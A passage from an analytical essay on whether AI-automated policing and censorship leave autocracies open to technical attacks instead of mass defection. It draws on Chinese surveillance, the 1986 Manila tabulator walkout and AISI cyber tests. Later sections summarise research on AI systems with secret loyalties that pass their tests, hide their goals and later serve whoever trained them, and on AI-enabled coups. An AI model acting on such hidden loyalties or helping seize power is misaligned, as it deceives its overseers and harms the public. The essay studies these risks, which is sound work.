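B keeps 105 units after a mutiny only if its machines run themselves. In practice, people check the alerts, update the software and repair the equipment. Suppose the machines' output falls in proportion to the share of people who defect. If half of B's people defect, the rest provide 15 units and the machines 45. The total of 60 is just enough for quiet times and far too little for an uprising. A also ends up with 60, so B no longer does better than A in a mutiny but is still far more exposed to outages.

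Most systems fall between these extremes. Let P and M be the units from people and machines, and d the share of people who defect. Let k be the degree to which the machines depend on those people, from 0 if they run themselves to 1 if their output falls in proportion. The capacity left after a defection is

P(1 − d) + M(1 − kd)

If half of B's staff defect, this comes to 105 − 45k, which is at least 100 only if k is 1/9 or less. B therefore reaches 100 only if losing half its staff reduces its machines' output by no more than about 6 per cent.

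A ruler who automates most of the work but still needs people to run the machines may be worse off than before, because he is as exposed to a mutiny as A and as exposed to an outage as B. Automation protects him from mutiny only when he can also do without nearly all of the operators.

### What AI does for police and censors

Online censorship is probably the most automated part of any enforcement system today. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese systems that scan vast amounts of content and delete banned material within seconds. It also reviews more than 100 advertisements for censors' jobs and finds that the system still depends on people for the cultural and political judgement that software lacks. China's standard for generative AI seems to reflect the same preference for human judgement. When developers check samples of their training data by hand, 96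 per cent of the items must pass, compared with 98 per cent for automated sampling. Ryan and colleagues expect further advances to remove most of the remaining need for human reviewers.

China is also upgrading its street cameras. OODA Loop's *China Overhauls World's Biggest Surveillance Network with Advanced AI* summarizes a Financial Times analysis of more than a dozen procurement documents. The analysis found that local governments across the country are deploying AI systems as Beijing pushes the police to predict trouble. According to Adevărul's *Revoluție în supraveghere*, a Romanian account of the same analysis, operators can now search footage by typing a description such as "woman in a red hat", while older systems needed a picture. The software also alerts them when a crowd forms or somebody lingers near a sensitive site. The equipment is cheap. One tender in Sichuan province set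 aside about $132,000 for 175 cameras, or roughly $750 each, and many projects keep the old cameras and replace only the servers.

In these systems, a machine finds something and a person acts on it. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for software that warns the police as an incident begins to develop, and a government plan to combine human and machine responses. Zhang's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (2026) reports that firms at a police-equipment expo in Beijing in June showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and core motivation. These sales claims don't show that the police rely on such cameras. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and notes that criminal cases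 fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025, but crime can fall for many reasons.

China's surveillance system still has a large human part. Tibetan Review's *China exporting its surveillance state to others to help entrench their power* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the policing model that President Xi Jinping has named after Fengqiao, a town notorious in the Mao era for encouraging neighbours to inform on one another. Police have visited minority families at home as well as watching them by camera. China exports the model through training as well as equipment, and has held nearly 900 police-training sessions for at least 138 countries since 2000.

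Crowd control is the least automated task. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026) describes a police station in Bantian, Shenzhen, with humanoid robots, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol cars. In crowded places, such robots deliver safety messages, give directions and watch busy junctions. The authorities say the robots assist officers and do not replace them. One model is 1.38 metres tall and weighs about 40 kilograms, so it is unlikely to stop a determined crowd.

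On this evidence, China's censorship resembles B, though it still needs operators. Its policing resembles A with a growing number of machines, and people do almost all of its crowd control. RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, which draws on Chinese security journals and planning documents, found that the Ministry of Public Security profiles the whole population, while other agencies have narrower tools. Iran and Belarus are closer to A because they still rely on policemen and militiamen to make arrests and control the streets.

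A regime can also add machines while keeping its officers. Hong Kong switched on facial recognition across its network of about 5,000 police cameras on 16 November 2026, and the authorities plan to have 60,000 cameras by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. The police say the cameras have helped them make more than 2,800 arrests since 2024. In a statement reported by Zhao (2026) in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, they said that officers would still review whatever the system flagged and that the system would free officers for other police work. This account is plausible, though the police have an interest in reassuring residents who worry about false matches.

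Suppose a third invented regime, C, gets 90 units from people and 90 from machines. Its machine dependence is 50 per cent, twice A's, but in an outage it keeps the same 90 units as A. If its machines run themselves, it keeps 135 after losing half its people. Machine dependence endangers a ruler mainly if he has let his human force shrink below what he needs in an outage. He may be tempted to do so, because police cost money and a large armed force can overthrow him.

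### Earlier research on China

Two older studies found that surveillance technology strengthened Chinese local governments. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by Xu Xu, compared counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. Counties with the systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. This suggests that the technology added to police work rather than replacing police. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

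In November 2022, protests against China's covid controls broke out in several cities. For years, colour codes in an app had determined who could travel or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a surveillance system built to identify individuals had difficulty containing mass protest. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules on 7 December, and the authorities detained or pressured some protesters.

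These events are consistent with the earlier findings, since cameras could make protests rarer on average and still fail to stop a nationwide wave. Economic strain also pushed the government to change course. But the protests suggest that the technology works best before a crowd forms and after it disperses, when the police can deal with people one at a time. The evidence of automation is weakest for uprisings, which is when a ruler needs his 100 units.

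### A ruler who needs nobody

If k fell to zero and machines could also make arrests and clear streets, defection would lose most of its power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this could happen. AI that surpassed the best human experts and could control robots might replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers that even dictators now depend on. A ruler has to win and keep soldiers' allegiance, but developers could build AI systems to follow one person's orders. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, because machines would do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped him to power.

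The argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was in April 2025, when the report was written. Armies and governments would also have to deploy it widely, and leaders would have to get systems that obey them even when their orders break the law. The report predicts that military systems will be closely scrutinized, but says that competition between armies could rush their deployment and that a crisis could weaken the scrutiny. For physical work, it cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 if manufacturers scaled up production. People disagree about whether and when AI will become that capable, but in 2025 many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

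The report also contains the best argument that a technical attack could end a highly automated regime. According to the report, hacking could not enable a coup against today's armies because their autonomous systems are too few and too limited. In an army of autonomous machines, however, an attacker might disable some and seize control of others. Historically, a few battalions have been enough for a coup if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If AI from a single developer designed most of the machines, they might also share flaws, so one method of attack could work on most of them.

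Such an attack would pass the hardest of the three tests set out at the start, since it could remove the ruling group from power without any soldier changing sides. Unlike leaks and outages, it would also give the attackers an armed force. But the attackers in Forethought's scenarios, such as a president or a small circle of officials, have exclusive access to the most powerful hacking tools, which dissidents would be unlikely to have. A group that seized power by hijacking an army would also need little consent from anyone, so it could easily replace one autocracy with another.

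Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and divide control over it, so that no single person can use it for a coup. A dictator who did this would be less vulnerable to a flaw shared by his AI systems, but several people could then refuse his orders, which he had automated his army to prevent. If he keeps control to himself, he gives attackers a single target. RAND sees an early form of this problem in China, where centralized AI platforms create new single points of failure.

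### False alarms and the people who check them

Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI will never give rulers reliable advance warning of who will oppose them. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people, and if the police lower it to catch more real opponents, the system also flags more harmless people.

Because active opponents are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose software that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the police let the software act alone, they punish thousands of innocent people and create new enemies. If an officer spends an hour checking each flag, every scan creates 10,000 hours of work, or about five years for one person.

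Better accuracy would change this arithmetic a great deal, so the article's claim that no amount of processing power can change it is too strong. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, whom one officer could check in less than three weeks. Future software might also do much of the checking.

Two of their other points are harder to answer. People who learn what the software looks for start using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so the system is always learning from outdated behaviour. Local officials also distort the data to please their superiors, hiding unrest when the central government wants stability and exaggerating threats when it wants vigilance. RAND likewise found that preemptive policing increases false positives and that local officials still have strong incentives to manipulate data.

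Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognizing people the police already know, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human reviewers. Their main claim is about finding unknown opponents in a large population, while Forethought's is about replacing the people who carry out orders. A ruler could replace those people even if he couldn't find unknown opponents. False alarms also matter less to a ruler who depends less on people. Anger at wrongful arrests is dangerous when the victims' relatives serve in the police or pay the taxes, but it can do little to a ruler whose machines do both the policing and the work. The calibration problem is therefore a strong reason to doubt that today's regimes can automate repression, but a weaker reason to doubt that the regimes Forethought describes could.

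Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that much of the power of surveillance comes from people's belief that someone may be watching, which leads them to censor themselves far beyond what the state could actually monitor. They call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. If they are right, some of B's 90 machine units exist only because citizens believe in them. An outage that everyone notices could destroy that belief, and repairing the equipment would not necessarily restore it. A ruler who hides an outage loses little of this deterrent.

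### The vote counters in Manila

Defections by technical staff can also damage the systems a regime relies on. On 9 February 1986, two days after a presidential election in the Philippines, about 30 computer technicians walked out of the hall in Manila where they were tabulating votes for the election commission. Their printouts showed the challenger, Corazon Aquino, narrowly ahead, while the public tally board showed President Marcos leading, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Counters claim proof of fraud*. That evening Marcos led by 150,000 votes in the commission's count, while Aquino led by 750,000 in a citizens' group's count.

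The technicians had designed the system, and they took programs, data disks and passwords with them. Pedro Baraoidan, the head of the project, swore in an affidavit that his remaining staff could not update the tally board until about 20 hours later. The affidavit appears in *A Path to Democratic Renewal*, the National Democratic Institute and National Republican Institute's report of an international observer mission.

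Baraoidan denied any manipulation. He said that to speed up the count, he had begun to include summary reports from whole groups of precincts without telling the technicians, and that this explained the difference. The commission's investigators accepted his account without hearing from the technicians, who were in hiding. The observers were convinced that the citizens' count was accurate but acknowledged that the walkout was not statistical evidence of fraud.

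In a statement republished by the Philippine news site Rappler, the technicians denied any party ties and said they had left because the discrepancy offended their professional ethics. They did not say that anyone had ordered them to cheat. An observer interviewed by International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, recalled them claiming they had been told to manipulate the count. Their own statement is probably more reliable because they wrote it soon after the event.

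The technicians' walkout did more political than technical damage. The National Assembly still declared Marcos the winner on 15 February, after adding up paper certificates from the provinces and cities in a process separate from the technicians' count. International IDEA places the walkout at the start of a sequence in which the observers condemned the election, the military split, crowds demonstrated and the United States changed its policy. Marcos then went into exile. How much the walkout contributed is uncertain, since the citizens' count had already given people reason to doubt the official one, and the military rebellion happened closer to his fall.

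If an unknown attacker had wiped the same disks, the count would have stopped for a similar time, but Marcos could have blamed the opposition for sabotage. The technicians could say what they had seen, and they were credible because they had built the system. They were only about 30 people, a tiny fraction of the state's employees, but without them the system produced nothing for most of a day. Formulas that reduce output in proportion to the number of people who leave can badly understate the effect of losing specialists.

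### Fewer people to win over or to watch

Automation could leave a regime dependent on a few people like the Manila technicians. Whether this makes them more powerful depends largely on how the ruler divides control among them. Suppose ten engineers run a system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a particular order, whatever the others do. If any one of them can stop the system by refusing, the chance that it stops is 65 per cent. The chance falls to 26 per cent if stopping it takes two of them, and to 7 per cent if it takes three.

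In a force of 10,000 policemen with the same individual reluctance, about 1,000 would refuse and 9,000 would carry on. A ruler with a large force nearly always loses some of it and keeps most, while one with ten engineers may lose nothing or everything.

However, engineers who share an office do not decide independently. In Manila, about 30 people compared figures, consulted one another and left together. Splitting control among colleagues who trust each other protects the ruler less than the calculation implies, because one refusal can quickly lead everyone to refuse, as among the ten officers.

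A small staff is also easier to watch. A ruler who cannot afford to follow 10,000 policemen can tap ten engineers' phones, record every command they type and pay them well. AI may help him watch them. The Chinese platforms in RAND's study detect corruption among officials and monitor sensitive individuals and their networks, so a regime can use them on its own staff. But skilled staff are hard to replace, and a regime that drives them abroad, as Belarus did, may have to put up with those who remain.

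Some of these people may not live in the country they help to police. A government that buys its surveillance system from a Chinese company may depend on that company's engineers to maintain it. Like the foreign troops whom rulers have used against their own subjects, these engineers have few ties to the crowd and less reason to refuse. But they are loyal to their employer, and a foreign government could order them to leave.

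Technical control also gives insiders power over citizens that once required many policemen. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how, during a 2022 banking scandal in China's Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest, which required no roadblocks or arrests. A sympathetic official with the same access could presumably have turned the codes green again, and his superiors might not have noticed for some time.

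The ruler probably has the advantage when he has time to divide up access, screen his staff and train replacements, but the technicians have it when he introduces a system in a hurry or has to change it during a crisis. Marcos called the 1986 election early, and his election commission's computer project had no such safeguards. Baraoidan changed the counting method overnight, and the people who could spot the difference also had the disks and passwords.

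## The case for substitution, premise by premise

No regime has yet handed most of its policing to machines, so the argument that an attack could end such a regime while its people stayed loyal has to be partly hypothetical. Put as strongly as possible, it has six premises:

1. The regime's enforcement rests on machines.
2. An attacker can make those machines fail together.
3. They stay down long enough for somebody to take power.
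4. The regime has no human fallback, or cannot recall one in time.
5. Citizens or rivals notice the outage and act.
6. Whoever controls the attack does not simply inherit the machinery.

If the first five premises are true, the regime ends. The autocracy ends only if the sixth is also true, because an attacker who took over the cameras and robots could use them to rule.

The conclusion can be unlikely even if each of the six premises is plausible. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 per cent. The premises aren't independent, because a ruler who dismisses his police makes both the first and the fourth more likely, so the combined chance would be higher than that for a thoroughly automated regime. But even the first premise is doubtful for the regimes that exist today.

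### Whether enforcement rests on machines

Even in China, which has an unusual amount of surveillance technology, daily policing depends on manpower. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, call local police bureaus extraordinarily labour-intensive. Officers were testing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for analysing faces and crowds on video, but mostly used them for basic tasks such as drafting documents. The software has since improved, but police forces are slow to reorganize.

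Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that Iran's regime installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, and women kept breaking it. The cameras also did not keep crowds off the streets in January 2026.

One reply is that the argument concerns future regimes. Another is that machines may matter more than their share of the work suggests. In the city whose cameras identify 500 suspects a day but whose police can arrest only 20, the cameras could lose 96 per cent of their output without reducing arrests. But if the cameras stopped completely and officers could find only five suspects a day without them, arrests would fall by three-quarters, even with every officer at his post. The argument therefore depends on the machines failing together, since a partial outage might not reduce arrests at all.

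### Whether the machines can fail together

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its security software. According to the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), engineers withdrew it 78 minutes later. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. Delta Air Lines had to cancel thousands of flights. The failure was an accident, but it shows how widely one fault can spread when many organizations take updates from the same supplier.

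The accident also shows how variety in software limits the damage. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, report that it hit less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, and computers running Mac or Linux software had no trouble. A police state may have less variety than the world market, particularly if it insists on domestic products. Cheung and Lau found dozens of Chinese army procurement documents, issued over six months, for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private firms won most of these contracts, so the army has several suppliers whose products may share one underlying model. The number of documents is still small, since the army's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day.

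Cities can use the same AI model without relying on the same machines. In February 2025, Shenzhen installed the full version of DeepSeek's R1 model on its own government cloud, as Shenzhen Government Online reported. A local copy has the same flaws as every other copy, but it keeps running when another city's copy stops. Chinese military researchers similarly want to put models on drones so that the drones keep working when an enemy cuts their connection. But some of these researchers think the largest models won't fit on small craft, and that more compact models reason less well and sometimes recommend reckless tactics. Offline copies make a regime's AI harder to shut down, though some perform worse.

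Updates change all the copies at once. After the 2024 accident, CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them. A regime could do the same, but delaying an update leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. The consulting firm McKinsey, quoted by CBS News, describes this as a trade-off between protection against attacks and stability.

Buying from several suppliers protects a regime well in quiet times but may leave it more exposed in a crisis. Suppose a regime gets its machines in equal parts from three suppliers, and an attack has an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping each supplier's share. In quiet times the regime can manage on one share, so the attacker has to stop all three. The chance of that is 0.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if there were a single supplier. During an uprising, however, the regime might need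 all its machines. Stopping any one share would then be enough, and the chance of that is 49 per cent, although the regime would probably lose only some of its machines.

These figures also depend on the suppliers failing independently, which they may not do if they all build on the same model. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. The premise that many systems could fail together is plausible if the ruler has standardized to save money. He can make it much less plausible by paying for separate suppliers, separate models and local copies, and he is more likely to do so after one attack.

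### How long the machines stay down

Five days after the CrowdStrike accident, more than 97 per cent of its customers' Windows systems were back online, and after ten days about 99 per cent were. The company says that particular fault cannot recur. Nobody was working against its engineers, and customers wanted the repairs to succeed, so a regime under attack might recover more slowly.

If the first outage lasts 10 days and the regime learns enough from each attack to halve the length of the next outage, the outages last 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 days, and so on. However many times the attacker strikes, the later outages add up to less than 10 days, so the total stays below 20. In general, if the first outage lasts D days and each later one lasts r times as long as the one before, with r less than 1, the total stays below D/(1 − r). This limit depends heavily on r, which is higher the less the regime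 learns from each attack.

| Length of each outage compared with the one before (r) | Limit on the total, if the first lasts 10 days |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13 days |
| 0.5 | 20 days |
| 0.75 | 40 days |
| 0.9 | 100 days |
| 1 | No limit |

If a regime halved the length of each successive outage, an attacker who wanted 180 days of outages in total would need the first to last 90 days. The total also overstates his advantage, because the days may be years apart and an uprising needs them to be consecutive. The longest unbroken outage is the first one, unless each new attack lands before engineers have repaired the damage from the last.

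Nobody has measured r for an enforcement system. Large attacks hit Iran's petrol stations in October 2021 and December 2023, so the regime did not learn enough from the first to prevent the second. But it recovered quickly. AP's *Suspected cyberattack renders most gas stations in Iran out of service* (2023) reports that the second attack stopped nearly 70 per cent of stations. A day later the head of the state fuel distributor said that almost all were working again, although only 40 per cent could take the cards that Iranians use to buy subsidized fuel, according to IranWire's *Issues Persist at Iran's Gas Stations After Hack*. Officials have reason to exaggerate a recovery, but drivers could easily have noticed a large exaggeration.

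Defections add up differently from outages because officers who change sides seldom return. If 2 per cent of a force left every month and nobody came back, the regime would lose over a fifth of it in a year. With the halving outages, it would be without its machines for less than 20 days in the same year, or about 5 per cent of the time.

An attacker might do better to destroy systems than to interrupt them. NotPetya, for example, permanently erased data. A regime could restore its data from backups, though, because this argument assumes that the people who maintain them are loyal. If the attack destroyed the robots, the regime would need time to build or buy more. A short outage would be enough for a coup, but the officers who staged it would be defectors. Without defectors, the outage would probably have to last for weeks at least.

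### Whether people can fill the gap

When hackers attacked Iran's petrol stations in 2023, some stations kept selling fuel by working their pumps by hand, The Record reported. A police force can also fall back on manual work if it still has enough officers or can find them.

The gap in enforcement lasts until the regime repairs its machines or calls up enough people to replace them, whichever comes first. Suppose the machines did the essential work of 3,000 policemen, and the regime can call up 300 replacements a day from among retired officers, soldiers and party militiamen. The gap closes after ten days even if the machines never work again, so a longer outage doesn't help the attacker. The attacker needs a regime that is slow both to repair its machines and to call up replacements.

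Rulers may well keep enough soldiers to take over if AI enforcement fails. Most want soldiers to deal with foreign enemies, and some can borrow them from an ally. Keeping a few thousand men in reserve is a small expense compared with losing power. But a ruler who automated partly to escape coups may not want a large armed reserve, and armies may also automate for the same reasons as the police. Officers would also lose their skills. After ten years of letting software choose whom to question, few might know their districts well enough to find suspects themselves.

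Recalling people also brings back the risk of defection that automation had removed. The ruler would be arming unvetted men who could see that he was in trouble. If they refused his orders, the regime would fall through defection, and the attack would only have created the opportunity for it. This may be the most realistic way for an attack to bring down a highly automated regime, but the attack would then be a complement to defection rather than a substitute for it.

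### Whether anyone acts

Some outages are much easier to notice than others. When censorship software stops, forbidden posts stay online, so the public can see that it has failed. Anyone who reads the replies to one of these posts knows that other people have seen it too, and people can now arrange a meeting online. A broken camera looks the same as a working one, so people might never learn that they could safely gather. Officials would know first and would have good reason to keep quiet.

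Anastasopoulos and Lian expect fear to turn quickly to anger once everybody knows that state surveillance has gaps. They cite research on algorithm aversion, which found that people who see an algorithm make mistakes can become less willing to defer to it. This is weak support, because ignoring a computer's forecast is much safer than ignoring a policeman.

Iranians have had several chances to react to a conspicuous failure. In July 2021 hackers put false notices of cancelled trains on display boards across the country and told passengers to ring 64411, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Israel-Iran Cyber War, Gas Station Attack*. The number belonged to Khamenei's office, and it appeared again in the first attack on the petrol stations. Millions of people must have noticed the attacks, but no uprising followed. But the hackers had not touched the police, so protesting was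 no safer than before. These cases show only that inconvenience and embarrassment are not enough to start an uprising.

People also have to believe that the regime will fall before the outage ends. Someone who joins a crowd on the third day of a ten-day outage may appear in other people's videos, which the police can search once their software is working again. If he expects the regime to survive, he is safer at home, and if most people reason this way, it does survive. The regime can make people more cautious by cutting off the internet, as Iran did twice in 2026, so that nobody can find out how many others would join.

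Rivals inside the regime are in a better position to exploit an outage. They hear about it early, and if it stops the eavesdropping on senior officers, generals can safely ask one another questions that would normally end their careers. But a general who then moves against the ruler has defected. An attack can end a regime without defection only if citizens, outsiders or the attacker take the opportunity, and ordinary citizens are the last to learn of it.

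### Who ends up with the machines

An attacker who only disables the machines needs all the earlier premises to hold. An attacker who hijacks them can worry less about repairs or recalled policemen, because he can use the machines against whoever tries to take them back. Greater control of the system makes him more likely to end the regime, but also less likely to end the autocracy, because he could use the machines to rule in its place.

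Three kinds of attacker would face this choice with different resources and motives.

| Attacker | Advantage | Temptation | Likely result of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Money, and years to prepare in secret | To keep its access for spying, or to control the next government with it | A client government, or no change |
| Palace faction | Lawful access, and officials who already obey it | To keep everything and replace only the man at the top | A new leader, possibly a new regime |
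| Dissident group | The best reason to dismantle the system | To use it for a while against the old ruler's supporters | Freer politics if it can govern, or capture of the system by somebody better armed |

The foreign intelligence service is the most capable of these attackers but may not want the regime to end. Israel, for instance, reportedly used its access to Tehran's cameras for spying and left them running. A palace faction is the most likely to take over the system intact, but its members are defectors, so its success would not show that attacks can replace defection.

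Dissidents probably couldn't run a captured system for long even if they wanted to. Maschmeyer argues that attackers have limited control over systems other people designed. Operating one across a whole country is also harder than interrupting it. This inability makes the sixth premise more plausible for dissidents, but it also leaves the system for others to restore. If dissidents did take office, they would have to keep order and would want the police files as evidence for trials. Either would be a good reason to delay dismantling the system.

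A fourth possibility is an AI developer, who would not have to break in. Forethought describes systems with secret loyalties, which pass their tests, serve their official owner and later act for whoever arranged their training. Researchers have built small-scale demonstrations of AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. A ruler who buys his police software from a company cannot easily rule this out. If the company's chief used such a system to overthrow him, the regime would end without any soldier changing sides, but the new ruler would control every machine.

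### AI in attack and defence

AI may shorten the months or years of preparation that technical attacks have usually needed. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December two models from the American company OpenAI had broken into a much better protected network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they succeeded in every completed run, even though the institute had not planted a way in, while an older OpenAI model failed every time.

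The newer model's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The network simulated a company, not a power grid, so the result can't show how much faster hackers could now prepare a blackout like Kyiv's in 2016.

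Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends.

The December test favoured the attackers in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No person or AI system responded to the intrusion, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected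 organization or evade a capable security team. But he adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. In his own article, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he writes that AI progress changes the risk calculus for all organizations, which must include police ministries.

Evidence from real attacks is mixed. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Figures Google published two months later suggest that attackers are speeding up too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), the number of software flaws made public each month doubled between January and July 2026. The number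 that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Google's researchers think most of the increase came from faster attacks on flaws that were already public, possibly with AI's help. Regimes that rely on old equipment or pirated software, as Iran does, are especially exposed because they are slow to fix such flaws.

Dissidents will probably get these tools only a little later than governments. AISI found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The NCSC expects open models to reach the level of the December test during 2027. Open models matter to dissidents because a company can withdraw a closed model at any time, and Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that activists who send their data to a company's servers may endanger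 themselves. They also point out that regimes still have more resources, and that companies based in autocracies make many of the open models.

AI could lengthen or shorten outages. If an attacker can find a new flaw while engineers are still closing the last one, r stays near 1 and outages can go on indefinitely. If the engineers' AI tools find the flaws first, r falls. A regime like Belarus, which reportedly struggles to find skilled staff, might gain more from such tools than a better-staffed one. The NCSC's advice to fix flaws within hours, keep tested backups and rehearse recovery is as useful to a secret police force as to a hospital. A regime can also disconnect a system to protect it from an attacker, but that also causes an outage.

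More capable AI would also make it easier for rulers to replace police officers, so the first two premises may become more plausible together. This gives us much less reason to think that citizens would act in time, or that the winner would give up the machines.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose a country of 20 million people has 60,000 policemen, all loyal. At midnight, every camera, police database, censorship program and patrol robot stops working. They all start again 24 hours later, undamaged.

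In a second country of the same size, machines do nearly all the enforcement and most of the work. The ruler has only 2,000 human guards, who are also loyal. All his enforcement machines stop for a year.

| Premise | One day, loyal police | One year, almost no police |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement rests on machines | Fails | Holds |
| The machines fail together | Holds by assumption | Holds by assumption |
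| The outage lasts long enough | Fails | Holds |
| No human fallback in time | Fails | Holds for some months, then may fail |
| Somebody notices and acts | Fails for most people | Very probably holds |
| The attacker does not inherit the machinery | Does not arise | Uncertain |

In the first country, people notice by breakfast that banned posts are staying online, and by noon some are calling for a march. Police commanders telephone their men and send them to the main squares. A few thousand people turn out that evening, fewer than if people had expected the outage to last. The police arrest some of them and photograph the others, and within a week the software has identified most of the people photographed. The regime has lost a day of censorship and may have learned how to prevent a second outage. The outage would be far more dangerous if some of the regime's officers were already plotting,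 since they could talk freely for 24 hours, but then the regime would fall to a coup.

In the second country, each guard would have to control 10,000 people. The guards hold the palace and the television station, and for the first week most people stay at home because they suspect a trick. Then they notice nobody has received a fine or a visit, and opposition groups begin to meet openly. The ruler recruits as fast as he can. If he needs 30,000 men to control the country and can double his force every three months, he has 32,000 at the end of the year, just as the machines return. If he can triple it every three months, he passes 30,000 within nine months. A foreign ally might send that many soldiers in a few weeks. The crowd therefore has to move early, but it has months to do so, and a large enough crowd could storm the palace even if every guard fought to the end.

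The second regime would then have fallen without anyone inside it changing sides. The citizens would not have defected either, because the ruler had already stopped relying on them. In this extreme case, an attack would fully substitute for mass defection.

What would happen next is much less certain, since the new leaders would have no police or experienced officials. Rival groups might fight for control, and the state could collapse. The machines would also start working again at the end of the year. Unless the new government had dismantled them and erased their files by then, whoever controlled them could rule without the consent of the people who had just overthrown the old regime.
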